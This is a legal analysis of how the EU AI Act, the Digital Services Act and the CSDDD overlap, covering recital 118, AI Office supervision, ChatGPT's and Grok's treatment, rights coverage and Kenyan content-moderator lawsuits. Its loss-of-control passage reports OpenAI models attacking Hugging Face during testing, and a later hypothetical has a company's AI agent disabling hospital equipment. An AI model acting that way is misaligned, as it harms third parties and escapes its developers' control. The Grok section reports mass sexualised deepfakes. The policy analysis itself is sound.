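No court ruling or Commission guidance has settled how Article 1(3) applies to the AI Act or the DSA. BIICL asked the Commission to clarify which of the three laws has the more extensive and specific obligations. That clarification would help, but the Commission would also need to explain what counts as a conflict.

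The Commission consulted the public on its CSDDD guidelines from 12 June to 24 July 2026 and plans to publish them in the first quarter of 2027, according to Agence Europe's *Due diligence* (2026). BusinessEurope asked that the guidelines explain which rules take precedence when laws overlap, and gave batteries, conflict minerals, deforestation and forced labour as examples. But Article 19 of the CSDDD does not require the guidelines to cover the directive's relationship with other EU laws, so the Commission could leave the question open.

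Covington expects the guidelines, though not binding, to shape how supervisors and courts approach the CSDDD. Only the Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation of Article 1(3), and a suitable case is unlikely to reach the Court before companies have to comply in July 2029.

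## Which law governs an AI model built into a platform or search engine?

The AI Act and the DSA both apply to a general-purpose model that a company builds into a designated platform or search engine. Recital 118 of the AI Act suggests that a DSA risk assessment can satisfy some of the AI Act's duties. But the recital cannot cancel those duties, and it makes an exception for risks that the DSA does not cover. Since July 2026 the Commission has supervised most such AI under both laws.

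### What recital 118 presumes

Ostrander, the invented technology group, uses its own model to write the answers at the top of its search results. Recital 118 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118 AI Act and Digital Services Act when embedding AI models*, places a model in a designated service under the DSA's risk-management framework. The AI Act's "corresponding obligations" "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and "are identified in such models".

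The presumption could spare Ostrander duplicate work. If it has already examined in its yearly DSA assessment whether these answers spread false information about voting, it should not have to prove the same thing again under Article 55 of the AI Act.

However, the recital applies only "to the extent that" the model is part of the designated service, so it does not help Ostrander when it sells access to the model to banks or software firms. It also covers only duties that have a counterpart in the DSA. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA correspond to the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but they contain no equivalent of its duties to report serious incidents and protect the model's parameters from theft.

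The recital is unclear about cases where different companies provide the model and the search engine. Suppose Ostrander licensed the model from the small frontier laboratory with 300 employees. Ostrander would assess its search engine under the DSA, while the laboratory would have to meet the AI Act's duties for the model. It would be strange to presume that the laboratory had met those duties because Ostrander had assessed its search engine.

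### Why a recital cannot remove a duty

Recitals are the numbered statements of reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that they "do not bind on their own", but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. The Court of Justice has consistently held that a recital cannot justify departing from the articles.

Article 55 contains no exception for models in designated services. It contains a presumption of conformity for developers that comply with European harmonised standards, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The legislature could have added a similar sentence about the DSA but did not.

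Recital 118 can still influence how the AI Office applies the open wording of Article 55. The Office could accept the relevant parts of Ostrander's DSA assessment as evidence and ask for more only on other risks. But Ostrander could not rely on the recital to refuse to evaluate its model. The recital's exception supports this reading because it depends on someone identifying further risks in the model, and a developer that did no testing would be unlikely to find any.

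### Model risks outside the DSA

When the European Commission designated ChatGPT, its summary of the systemic risks under the DSA mentioned neither biological weapons nor loss of control. The omission is only weak evidence that the DSA excludes them, because the summary did mention public security, which is broad enough to include a terrorist attack.

A better test is where the risk comes from. Article 34 of the DSA covers risks that stem from a service and its related systems, or from how people use the service. If a terrorist asked Ostrander's search engine how to make a pathogen more contagious, the DSA would arguably cover the risk. It would not if the terrorist used another company's laboratory software built on the same model, or ran a stolen copy of the model. The AI Act's duties apply to the model itself, so Ostrander would have to consider all three routes.

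Loss of control is further from the DSA's subject. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while they were being tested, and the attack did not depend on anyone using ChatGPT, so a DSA assessment of ChatGPT would probably not have had to consider it.

The four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must assess therefore overlap with the DSA to different degrees:

| Risk under the code | What the DSA plausibly covers | What probably remains for the AI Act alone |
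|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help that users get from the search engine | Help through other products or a stolen copy |
| Loss of control | Little, perhaps an AI agent that the service offers to its users | Failures during training, testing and internal use |
| Cyber offence | Attacks that users plan with the search engine | Attacks through other products, or by the developer's own agents |
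| Harmful manipulation | Effects on elections, public debate and users' mental well-being | Manipulation outside the service |

### The AI Office's exclusive competence

The AI Office supervises models, but national authorities supervise most AI systems, the finished products built on those models. That division could have left Ostrander answering to the AI Office for its model and to a national authority for the search feature built on it.

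The AI Omnibus changed this by amending Article 75 of the AI Act. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The Office's competence also covers AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated platform or search engine.

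The exceptions cover AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, and certain high-risk systems in Annex III. They also cover AI for law enforcement, border management and the administration of justice, and systems of financial institutions that already have their own supervisors. The rule would work as follows for Ostrander and its customers:

| AI system | Supervisor of the system under the AI Act | Reason |
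|---|---|---|
| Search answers from Ostrander's own model | AI Office | Same developer, and a designated service |
| Search answers from the small laboratory's model | AI Office | Designated service |
| Ostrander's coding assistant, built on its own model | AI Office | Same developer |
| A travel agency's chatbot, built on Ostrander's model | National authority | Different developers and no designated service |
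| AI in a medical device that Ostrander makes | National authority | Exception for Annex I products |

In the travel agency's case, the AI Office would still supervise Ostrander's model.

Article 75 changes the supervisor and its powers, but not what a developer must do about systemic risk, so Ostrander's assessment must cover the same risks as before. The AI Office gains the power to inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines and periodic penalty payments. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Office will receive serious incident reports from the providers under its exclusive competence and can recover its costs when it establishes a breach.

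"Exclusive" refers only to supervision under the AI Act. The DSA still applies to Ostrander's search engine, with its own procedures and a role for the national coordinator. But the Commission now enforces both laws for that service and can compare Ostrander's DSA assessment with the report on its model. This fits the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, which calls for supervision without overlaps or "divergent enforcement".

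### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT is harder to classify than Ostrander's search engine because it began as a chatbot and gained web search later. Six months before the Commission designated ChatGPT, *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argued that the service met the DSA's tests.

The argument that an AI model can count as a search engine under the DSA is strongest for ChatGPT with web search. The DSA's definition covers searches on any subject and results "in any format", so a written summary with links can qualify. Recital 119 of the AI Act also says that a chatbot can provide a search engine if it searches, in principle, all websites. The fact that website owners can keep their pages out of ChatGPT's results should not disqualify it, because they can do the same with Google, which indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

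Lorente and Gardhouse extend the argument to answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. They reason that the model learned from much of the internet and serves the same need for information. This is less convincing, because the definition requires a search of websites, and a model that answers from its parameters does not search any. They acknowledge that the DSA's rule for counting a search engine's users also refers to indexed information.

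Lorente and Gardhouse report that the search function alone had 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025. That is far above the user threshold, so the weaker argument was not needed to reach it.

They also think ChatGPT has features of an online platform, particularly custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users adapt for a specific purpose. They conclude that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, and that OpenAI should assess the risks of both.

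The Commission accepted only part of this argument in August 2026. It used "hybrid service" to mean a mix of chatbot and search engine, and it did not designate ChatGPT as a platform.

The designation does not settle whether OpenAI must assess all of ChatGPT or only part of it. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the chat interface does not necessarily search the web and that the decision does not appear to separate chat from search. They argue that the chat function could be a "related system" under Article 34, in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too. If a teenager discussed self-harm with ChatGPT and the model answered without searching, whether the DSA covered that conversation could depend on this point.

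Even if the argument fails, Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the DSA to apply to the model itself, because its training data and the way it ranks sources affect what users learn about an election or a disease. OpenAI should also examine whether ChatGPT's choice of sources harms media pluralism, which Article 34 lists among the fundamental rights at risk. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using the DSA's rules on access to platform data to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. OpenAI must also account for its advertising system, since it announced shortly before the designation that it would let companies advertise in ChatGPT across Europe.

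It is also unclear whether recital 118 helps OpenAI, because it refers to models "embedded" in a designated service, and ChatGPT is arguably little more than a model with an interface and some tools. A court could easily read "embedded" more broadly, and the AI Omnibus expressly covers AI systems that constitute a designated service. But OpenAI's extra DSA duties do not begin until January 2027, so before then it need not have a DSA assessment that could replace any of its work under the AI Act.

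Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* notes that the Commission can revoke a designation if a service stays below the user threshold for a whole year. OpenAI would still owe the duties under Article 55 of the AI Act for its models after a revocation.

### Grok on X

Since 2024, X has offered Grok, a chatbot developed by the platform's own provider, within the social network. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, citing the New York Times and a campaign group, reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

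On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two suspected failures in how X introduced Grok's functions:

- X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being.
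- X may not have carried out the extra assessment that the DSA requires before a company launches a function with a critical impact on its risks, or sent it to the Commission.

The Commission also extended the investigation it opened in December 2023 to cover all systemic risks from X's recommender systems, including a planned switch to one based on Grok. The full press release, which IT-Online republished, lists Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2) of the DSA as the provisions X may have breached. It also says the Commission may impose interim measures if X makes no meaningful changes.

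The Commission relied on the DSA partly because it had few other options. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission had no direct leverage over AI systems like Grok at the time, when it could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

The case was still open in early December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) called it a "critical stress test" for the law in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The Commission does not appear to have published preliminary findings, and its December 2025 fine against X was for other breaches.

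Vergnolle reports that X has published three yearly risk reports, none of which mentions Grok. She argues in a forthcoming study that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it in either case. This argument is persuasive for the Grok that answers users in their posts on X. It is harder to apply to images made in the separate Grok app and never posted on X. Vergnolle says that Grok comes in three variants, but she does not explain in her article how the argument applies to each.

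Vergnolle also found that X's reports deal with the protection of minors mostly through age checks. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to her, users then generated and spread at least 23,000 such images with Grok.

Grok also exposes a flaw in the wording of recital 118. The presumption applies whenever a model is subject to the DSA's framework, even if the platform doesn't comply with it, and only risks outside the DSA can rebut it. The DSA covers sexual images of children, so the recital, read literally, would presume that Grok's developer had met its AI Act duties on the same risk that X is suspected of ignoring under the DSA. The AI Office should give a developer credit for a DSA assessment only if that assessment is adequate.

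Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited companies from putting on the EU market AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. It cannot apply to what happened in January, but a similar failure on X today could lead to proceedings under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed the ban or should instead have enforced its existing rules more vigorously.

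The DSA requires X to examine Grok because X is a very large platform, whereas the ban also covers a "nudification" app with a few thousand users. Article 55 of the AI Act might not cover the images at all, because the Act limits systemic risk to risks linked to high-impact capabilities, and even weak models can turn photographs of people into fake nudes.

### Complementary duties or duplicate work?

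Recital 118 of the AI Act describes the Act as "complementing" the duties of online services. Lorente and Gardhouse in effect support this view. They find that ChatGPT raises concerns in all four of the DSA's risk groups, and that these are as serious as the concerns raised by existing platforms and search engines. They want the DSA to fill what would otherwise be a gap. Vermeulen and Lemoine likewise see the DSA as a way to examine how a model affects the information that reaches the public.

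Mondaq gives more weight to the burden on companies and tells them to check the two laws for requirements that may conflict. MediaLaws' warning about double assessments and penalties would also apply to a model in a search engine.

The complementary view is stronger for most risks because the two laws require companies to assess different things. If Ostrander's search engine gives voters the wrong election date, the DSA requires Ostrander to find out how many people see such answers, whether its ranking makes them more prominent and whether some languages are worse affected. The AI Act requires it to consider whether the model's advanced capabilities, such as an ability to persuade voters more effectively than earlier models could, create a systemic risk. A simple factual error may not meet that test.

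The objection about duplication is stronger where both laws require the same evidence. If Ostrander tests how easily users can make the model write thousands of personalised political messages, it needs the results for both assessments. Testing this twice would add cost without making voters safer.

Article 91 of the DSA required the Commission to report by 17 November 2025 on how the DSA interacts with other EU laws. In a 2025 document that Lorente and Gardhouse quote, the Commission observed that the categories of platform and search engine are becoming "more and more intertwined". This helps to explain why the Commission was willing to designate a chatbot, but it does not determine how much of a DSA assessment counts under Article 55 of the AI Act. The Commission could answer that question in guidance, without new legislation, since it enforces both laws.

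## Which rights and harms does each law cover?

The CSDDD covers the rights listed in its annex and some others from the same treaties. The DSA and the AI Act refer more broadly to the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The difference matters most for freedom of expression, which the DSA names and the CSDDD's list omits. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties cover threats to freedom of expression only if those threats are specific to the most advanced models.

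### The list in the CSDDD

Part I of the Annex contains 16 rights and prohibitions, each tied to particular treaty articles. They protect:

- life, liberty and security, and freedom from torture
- privacy, honour and reputation
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion
- fair pay, safe work, trade unions and equal treatment in employment, with bans on forced labour and slavery
- children's health, education and standard of living, and their protection from child labour and sexual exploitation
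- land, clean water and other natural resources that people depend on.

For example, if Ostrander's data centre used so much water that a village's wells ran dry, the entry on environmental damage would apply, because it mentions excessive water consumption that denies people safe drinking water.

The list has no entry for freedom of expression or the right to vote, and its ban on unequal treatment concerns only employment. But under Article 3(1)(c)(ii), an unlisted right can still count if one of the treaties named in the Annex protects it. These are the two main UN human rights covenants, the Convention on the Rights of the Child and eight core conventions of the International Labour Organization. The European Parliament and Council attached three conditions:

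- A company or other legal entity can abuse the right.
- The abuse directly impairs a legal interest that the treaties protect.
- The company could reasonably have foreseen the risk, given its business, its sector and the places where it operates.

Human rights treaties bind states, and a company may be unable to violate some of the rights in them. For instance, only a court can deny a defendant a fair trial, so the right to a fair trial would probably fail the test.

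Freedom of expression can pass the test. Suppose a foreign government asks Ostrander to hide a journalist's lawful reports from its search results, and Ostrander agrees. Ostrander itself cuts the journalist off from readers, the loss is direct, and Ostrander knows what it is doing. The test is harder to apply to a filter that wrongly removes a few lawful pages among billions. Ostrander could reply that it is free to choose what its search engine shows and that an occasional mistake is not an "abuse". A worker paid less than a living wage does not need to make this argument, because the Annex already lists the right to a living wage.

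Parliament and the Council would have to amend the directive to add freedom of expression to the list in the Annex. The Commission may add references to further treaty articles by itself, but only within the scope of a right already listed. In a later review, it must consider whether the Annex should cover more kinds of harm, in particular harm to good governance.

### The Charter rights in the DSA and the AI Act

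Article 34 of the DSA names seven Charter rights: human dignity, private and family life, data protection, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection. The list follows the words "in particular", so a provider must also consider effects on other Charter rights. Harm to elections, public security or public health counts even if nobody can identify a violated right.

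The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights without naming any. Recital 110 gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples. CMPF, a research centre on media freedom at the European University Institute, points out that the definition does not mention the media, whereas the DSA expressly protects media pluralism.

The table compares six rights. In the last column, the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities.

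| Right | CSDDD | DSA, Article 34 | AI Act, Article 55 and the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | Not listed; must pass the three-part test | Named, with media freedom and pluralism | An example in the code |
| Privacy | Listed | Named, with data protection | An example in recital 110 and the code |
| Non-discrimination | Listed for employment; elsewhere it must pass the test | Named, for all areas of life | An example in recital 110 and the code |
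| Children's rights | Several listed, including protection from sexual exploitation | Named, and again in the group of risks to minors | The code gives child sexual abuse material as an example |
| Working conditions | Listed in detail | Not named, but the list is open | Not among the code's examples |
| Life | Listed | Not named, but the list is open; public health and security also count | Covered through public health, safety and the compulsory risk of weapons |

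Each law covers only some violations of the rights it names. If Ostrander secretly read its employees' private messages, the CSDDD would apply, because the employees work in Ostrander's own operations, but the DSA would not, because the harm does not stem from the search engine.

### The rights assessment in Article 27

The AI Act also protects rights where a company or public body uses a high-risk system. Article 27 requires certain users, which the Act calls deployers, to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These deployers include public bodies and companies that use AI for credit scoring.

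Suppose a large European bank wants to score loan applicants with a system built on Ostrander's model. Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027, the bank will have to set out:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the bank will do if harm occurs, including how applicants can complain.

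The bank must send the results to the national authority that supervises the system, using a template from the AI Office. If it has already assessed the same use under data protection law, the rights assessment supplements that assessment.

MediaLaws argues that giving this task to the deployer is a weakness because the deployer took no part in designing the system. The bank depends on the provider's documentation, so it may not learn why the model scores some applicants lower. MediaLaws also notes that the Act has no explicit rule for balancing one right against another, and warns that if engineers write the template without human rights lawyers, the assessment could become a form-filling exercise.

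If the bank is large enough, the CSDDD will also apply to it from July 2029. If the system refuses loans to women more often than to men with the same finances, the Annex's ban on unequal treatment does not apply, because it covers only employment. However, the UN covenant on civil and political rights prohibits discrimination more generally, so the refusals could meet the three-part test. A bank can discriminate, the women directly lose equal access to credit, and the bank could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable if its own Article 27 assessment had identified it.

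### The dispute over the Code of Practice

The four risks that the code requires developers to assess (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) mainly concern security and safety. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) placed discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material on a separate list "for potential consideration". Campaign groups objected that developers could treat the risks on this second list as optional.

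The independent experts who drafted the code gave two reasons for the short list. They wanted it to contain only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. They also considered some of the omitted risks serious but better handled by other rules. They cited the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the DSA, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the market power of the largest digital companies.

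When the final code was published in July 2025, the experts behind its safety and security chapter again defended the narrow reading. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would owe the duties. They asked the Commission to state that those duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

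The fullest criticism came from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the draft makes a rights risk pass two tests: the model must be powerful enough to fall under the extra duties, and someone must then show that the particular risk comes from the model's advanced capabilities. CDT would also consider scale, because an old problem such as bias can reach far more people if thousands of companies build on one model.

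CDT also argues that rights risks are connected to advanced capabilities. It cites research in which larger models processed African-American English better but were more biased against its speakers. This is good evidence that bias can grow with a model's size. It does not quite show that the bias is "specific" to the most advanced models, because it implies that smaller models are also biased, though to a lesser degree.

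*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission from 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT and others, says that all but one of the industry frameworks the drafters cited make no meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The letter makes this point against another argument for the short list, that it matches the safety frameworks companies already use. If the letter is right, the match shows only that companies had neglected the same subjects. The signatories add that how a developer trains and adjusts a model affects these risks, so managing them cannot be left to the companies that build on the model.

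The drafters have the better argument on the wording of the Act. If every rights risk from a powerful model counted, the word "specific" in Article 3(65) would add very little. But the word excludes risks case by case, and is no reason to treat fundamental rights as a class differently from public safety. For example, a model that could identify thousands of anonymous whistleblowers from their writing style might threaten privacy in a way that weaker models could not.

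The drafters' reliance on other laws is less convincing. Article 55 contains no exception for risks that another law also covers, and CDT shows that the other laws leave gaps. Suppose a small company uses Ostrander's model to build a dating-advice app, and the model gives worse advice to users from ethnic minorities. The app is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, and it is far too small for designation under the DSA. Article 27 does not apply, and the DMA contains no duty to assess fundamental rights. The GDPR may restrict how the companies use personal data, but the EU's data protection authorities decide case by case whether the GDPR applies to a model itself.

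The rules for high-risk systems can deal with some faults in the underlying model, although CDT suggests they cannot. They require a system's provider to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design. A provider of hiring software cannot retrain Ostrander's model, but it can test the scores for bias, correct them or choose another model. It needs good information from Ostrander to do so, and CDT rightly criticizes the draft code for letting developers withhold much of what they knew about bias in their training data.

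The final code addresses part of the criticism. It drops the phrase "for potential consideration" and includes fundamental rights in every signatory's search for further risks. Samwald and colleagues also added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk.

A signatory must therefore consider risks to rights, but it can conclude that none is specific to high-impact capabilities. If it concludes this about bias, it does not have to analyse bias further or decide how much is acceptable. So CDT's objection to the two tests still applies to the final text.

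### Whose conduct counts

A developer often supplies the means for harm that someone else commits. Article 55 of the AI Act covers risks from the use of a model, and the code defines "use" to include use by other actors. The risks Ostrander must assess can therefore include harm by a customer or a criminal. The DSA also covers harm that people use a service to commit.

The CSDDD is much narrower, because its "chain of activities" excludes what customers do with a product, and a criminal is not a business partner. Even a cloud company that resells access to the model may fall outside the chain, because the downstream part of the definition mentions products but not services, and access to a model looks more like a service. In most cases, a victim would have to argue that Ostrander's own design or release decisions caused the harm.

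### A biased hiring tool

Suppose Ostrander's hiring tool gives lower scores to applicants over 50. If Ostrander uses the tool to choose its own staff, the harm is clearly Ostrander's own impact under the CSDDD. The Annex's list of discrimination grounds includes sex, race and religion, but not age. The list is only illustrative, however, so Ostrander would probably need to show that the job itself justified the difference.

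If a city council buys the tool, the council, not Ostrander, rejects the applicants. Under the CSDDD, the harm would count as Ostrander's own impact only if the supervisor accepted the argument about design. The AI Act's high-risk rules handle this situation better. As the tool's provider, Ostrander must manage foreseeable risks to the rights of the council's applicants, and the council, as a public body, must carry out its own assessment under Article 27.

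The AI Act's systemic-risk duties add little here, because much simpler software can also discriminate by age. The DSA would matter if Ostrander's search engine showed job adverts mainly to younger people. Ostrander would then have to examine its advertising system, even if an advertiser had chosen the age group.

### Election manipulation by a chatbot

Suppose a political consultancy pays for access to Ostrander's model and uses it to create 50,000 fake voters to argue with real voters on a social network before an Italian election. Harmful manipulation is on the code's compulsory list, so Ostrander must assess this danger even though the consultancy is a customer.

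The DSA would require the social network to deal with the fake accounts if the network is a designated platform. Ostrander's assessment of its search engine would not cover them, because the conversations take place elsewhere. It would cover a chatbot in the search engine that steered voters towards one party.

The consultancy may have duties of its own. CMPF notes that the AI Act treats systems intended to influence elections as high-risk and prohibits some manipulative techniques. The consultancy built its system to influence elections, whereas Ostrander offered a model for general use.

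The CSDDD fits this case poorly. The right to vote is in the UN covenant on civil and political rights but not in the Annex's list, and it is unclear whether a company that deceives voters "abuses" that right. A lawyer could instead argue that covert persuasion interferes with freedom of thought, which is listed. Even if that argument succeeded, the consultancy would still be outside the chain of activities. If Ostrander itself secretly adjusted the model to favour a party, that would be its own conduct, and the only dispute would be whether it had abused a right the directive covers.

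Coverage also depends on where the harm occurs. The DSA concerns systemic risks in the Union, and Article 55 of the AI Act concerns risks at Union level. If the consultancy interfered in a Kenyan election, neither would clearly cover the harm. The CSDDD protects people anywhere, although the other obstacles would remain.

### Help with making a pathogen

Finally, suppose a terrorist group uses Ostrander's model to make a virus more contagious, and people die. Biological weapons are on the code's compulsory list, so Ostrander's risk assessment must cover this kind of misuse. The DSA would arguably apply only if the group used the search engine.

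The CSDDD's list includes the right to life, so the victims would not need the three-part test. It is harder to hold Ostrander responsible, though, because the terrorists did the killing. The Annex gives one example of a company's responsibility for killings by others, in which security guards kill someone because the company failed to instruct or control them. The victims' families could argue that Ostrander likewise failed to control a dangerous model.

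The comparison is weak because guards protect the company's property or staff, and the terrorists have no such connection with Ostrander. It would be stronger if one of Ostrander's own AI agents disabled a hospital's equipment during a test and a patient died, because Ostrander would have been running the agent itself, with no customer or criminal involved.

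## Who must look after data labellers and content moderators?

The firm that employs data labellers and content moderators is responsible for them under the labour law of the country where they work. The Kenyan lawsuits against Meta mainly concern whether the firm's client shares that responsibility, and the courts have not yet decided. Of the three EU laws, only the CSDDD will require the client to examine these workers' pay and conditions and act on what it finds.

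### How companies buy the work

A data labeller might draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs or choose the better of two chatbot answers. A content moderator decides whether to remove posts that users or software have flagged. The jobs overlap because developers need people to label a lot of violent material before they can train a model to recognise it.

Large companies buy much of this work from outsourcing firms. Sama, for example, moderated Facebook posts for Meta in Nairobi from 2019 to 2023, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. According to Meta's figures from June 2023, its moderators worked at more than 20 sites around the world and handled over two million posts a day.

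Developers can also use an online task platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they post thousands of small tasks. The people who accept them are usually self-employed and earn a few cents per task.

There may be several companies between the developer and the worker. A developer might hire an American firm whose Kenyan subsidiary employs the labellers, and that subsidiary might pass surplus work to a task platform. Each company keeps part of what the developer pays, and the developer may never learn who did the work.

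### The evidence on pay, insecurity and harm

Much of the public evidence on pay at Sama comes from individual workers. Diario de León's *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta* reports that a labeller using the name Kamau said he earned 32,154 Kenyan shillings a month plus a bonus of 2,173, slightly less than EUR 250 in total. If he worked 45 hours a week, that is under EUR 1.30 an hour. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* reports that three other Sama employees claimed to earn $2 an hour.

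Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage. Even if it did, the pay may still have been too low to live on. Kamau had earned about 7,000 shillings a month as a security guard, and the job at Sama let him move into his own home. But he said that after tax he had almost nothing left to cover his needs.

The evidence on job insecurity is stronger because some of it comes from the employer. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies after Meta ended a major contract, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Kamau says Sama had already begun to replace yearly contracts with one- or two-month ones.

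Two months before the redundancies, Swedish newspapers reported that Kenyan labellers were watching intimate videos recorded by Meta's smart glasses. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Some workers blamed colleagues who had spoken to the press, but Sama's management has never linked Meta's decision to the leak, according to PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*.

PressAfrik also reports that Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions at technology companies, gave Sama 3 points out of 10. Fairwork awards a point only if it has evidence that a company meets a standard, so a low score can result from bad conditions or from a lack of evidence.

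The medical evidence comes from reports filed in the lawsuit in late 2024, in which the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of about 185 former moderators. The reports are good evidence that many of the claimants are ill. They cannot establish how common the illness is among moderators in general, because people who are ill have more reason to sue and there was no comparison group.

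The moderators say they watched killings and child abuse for hours with too little access to counsellors, while Sama says it offered unlimited mental health support. Both sides have a lot of money at stake, and no court has yet tested their accounts at trial.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta and its contractors

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He said Sama paid irregularly and dismissed him for trying to form a union. He also alleged forced labour and human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to openDemocracy's *Facebook lawsuit in Kenya could affect Big Tech accountability across Africa*.

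A second group of moderators sued in March 2023. Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) counts 43 at that point, and later reports put the group at about 185. The moderators say Sama dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel, the next contractor, refused to hire them because they were on a blacklist. They are seeking $1.6 billion, more than $8 million each.

Meta argued that it had no activities in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The labour court rejected this argument at an early stage. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the court reasoned that the moderators did not need an employment contract with Meta to claim that it had violated their rights, because Meta provided and controlled the virtual workspace in which they worked. This reasoning could apply to any developer whose contractors' staff work inside its software.

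Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023. On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Kenyan courts could hear the claims against Meta, but it refused to make the companies keep paying the moderators until the case was over.

The case has moved slowly since then. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the labour court was due to give rulings on 12 February 2026 but postponed them. In April it ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to appear for cross-examination on a statement she made for the company. That order was only procedural, although the headline of allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* suggests that the moderators had won. By then the court had joined the second group's case to Motaung's.

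The most recent reported court date was 19 October 2026. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) stresses that the claims are not yet established. Four and a half years after Motaung sued, no court has decided whether Meta or its contractors broke the law.

Pressure on Meta has since grown. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports a new suit against Meta and Sama, seeking 120 million shillings for each claimant. In November The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

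A Kenyan bill could make it harder for future workers to sue the client. In December 2024, while the bill was still before parliament, President William Ruto said that Sama had approached him about its lawsuits, and he told the company that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that the High Court dismissed a challenge by 36 digital workers as premature. The National Assembly passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and in late September it was awaiting the president's signature.

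The bill makes outsourcing firms liable to their workers even if another company benefits from the work, which is not what Ruto promised Sama. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) concludes that the bill in effect frees clients such as Meta from liability. That may go too far, because making the contractor liable does not necessarily protect its clients. Much will depend on whether the courts treat the contractor's liability as exclusive.

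A separate Kenyan case concerns the people whom moderation should protect. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war. One of the Ethiopians is the son of a professor who was murdered after posts attacked him. The High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a review centre in Nairobi when they filed it. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, reports that the hearing on 12 November was to deal only with whether the claimants could add new evidence.

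### Why only the CSDDD reaches these workers' conditions

The CSDDD's chain of activities seems to cover moderation as well as data labelling, because it also includes upstream work related to "the provision of services". The European Parliament and Council put most of what the Kenyan moderators complain about in the Annex:

| Allegation in the Kenyan cases | Matching entry in the Annex |
|---|---|
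| Low pay | A fair wage and an adequate living wage |
| Traumatic work without enough support | Safe and healthy working conditions |
| Dismissal for organising a union | Freedom to form and join unions, without retaliation |
| Forced labour and trafficking | Bans on forced labour, slavery and trafficking |
| Discrimination | Ban on unequal treatment in employment |

The Annex's entry on working conditions does not mention mental health, but a supervisor could hardly call a job healthy if it regularly caused psychiatric illness.

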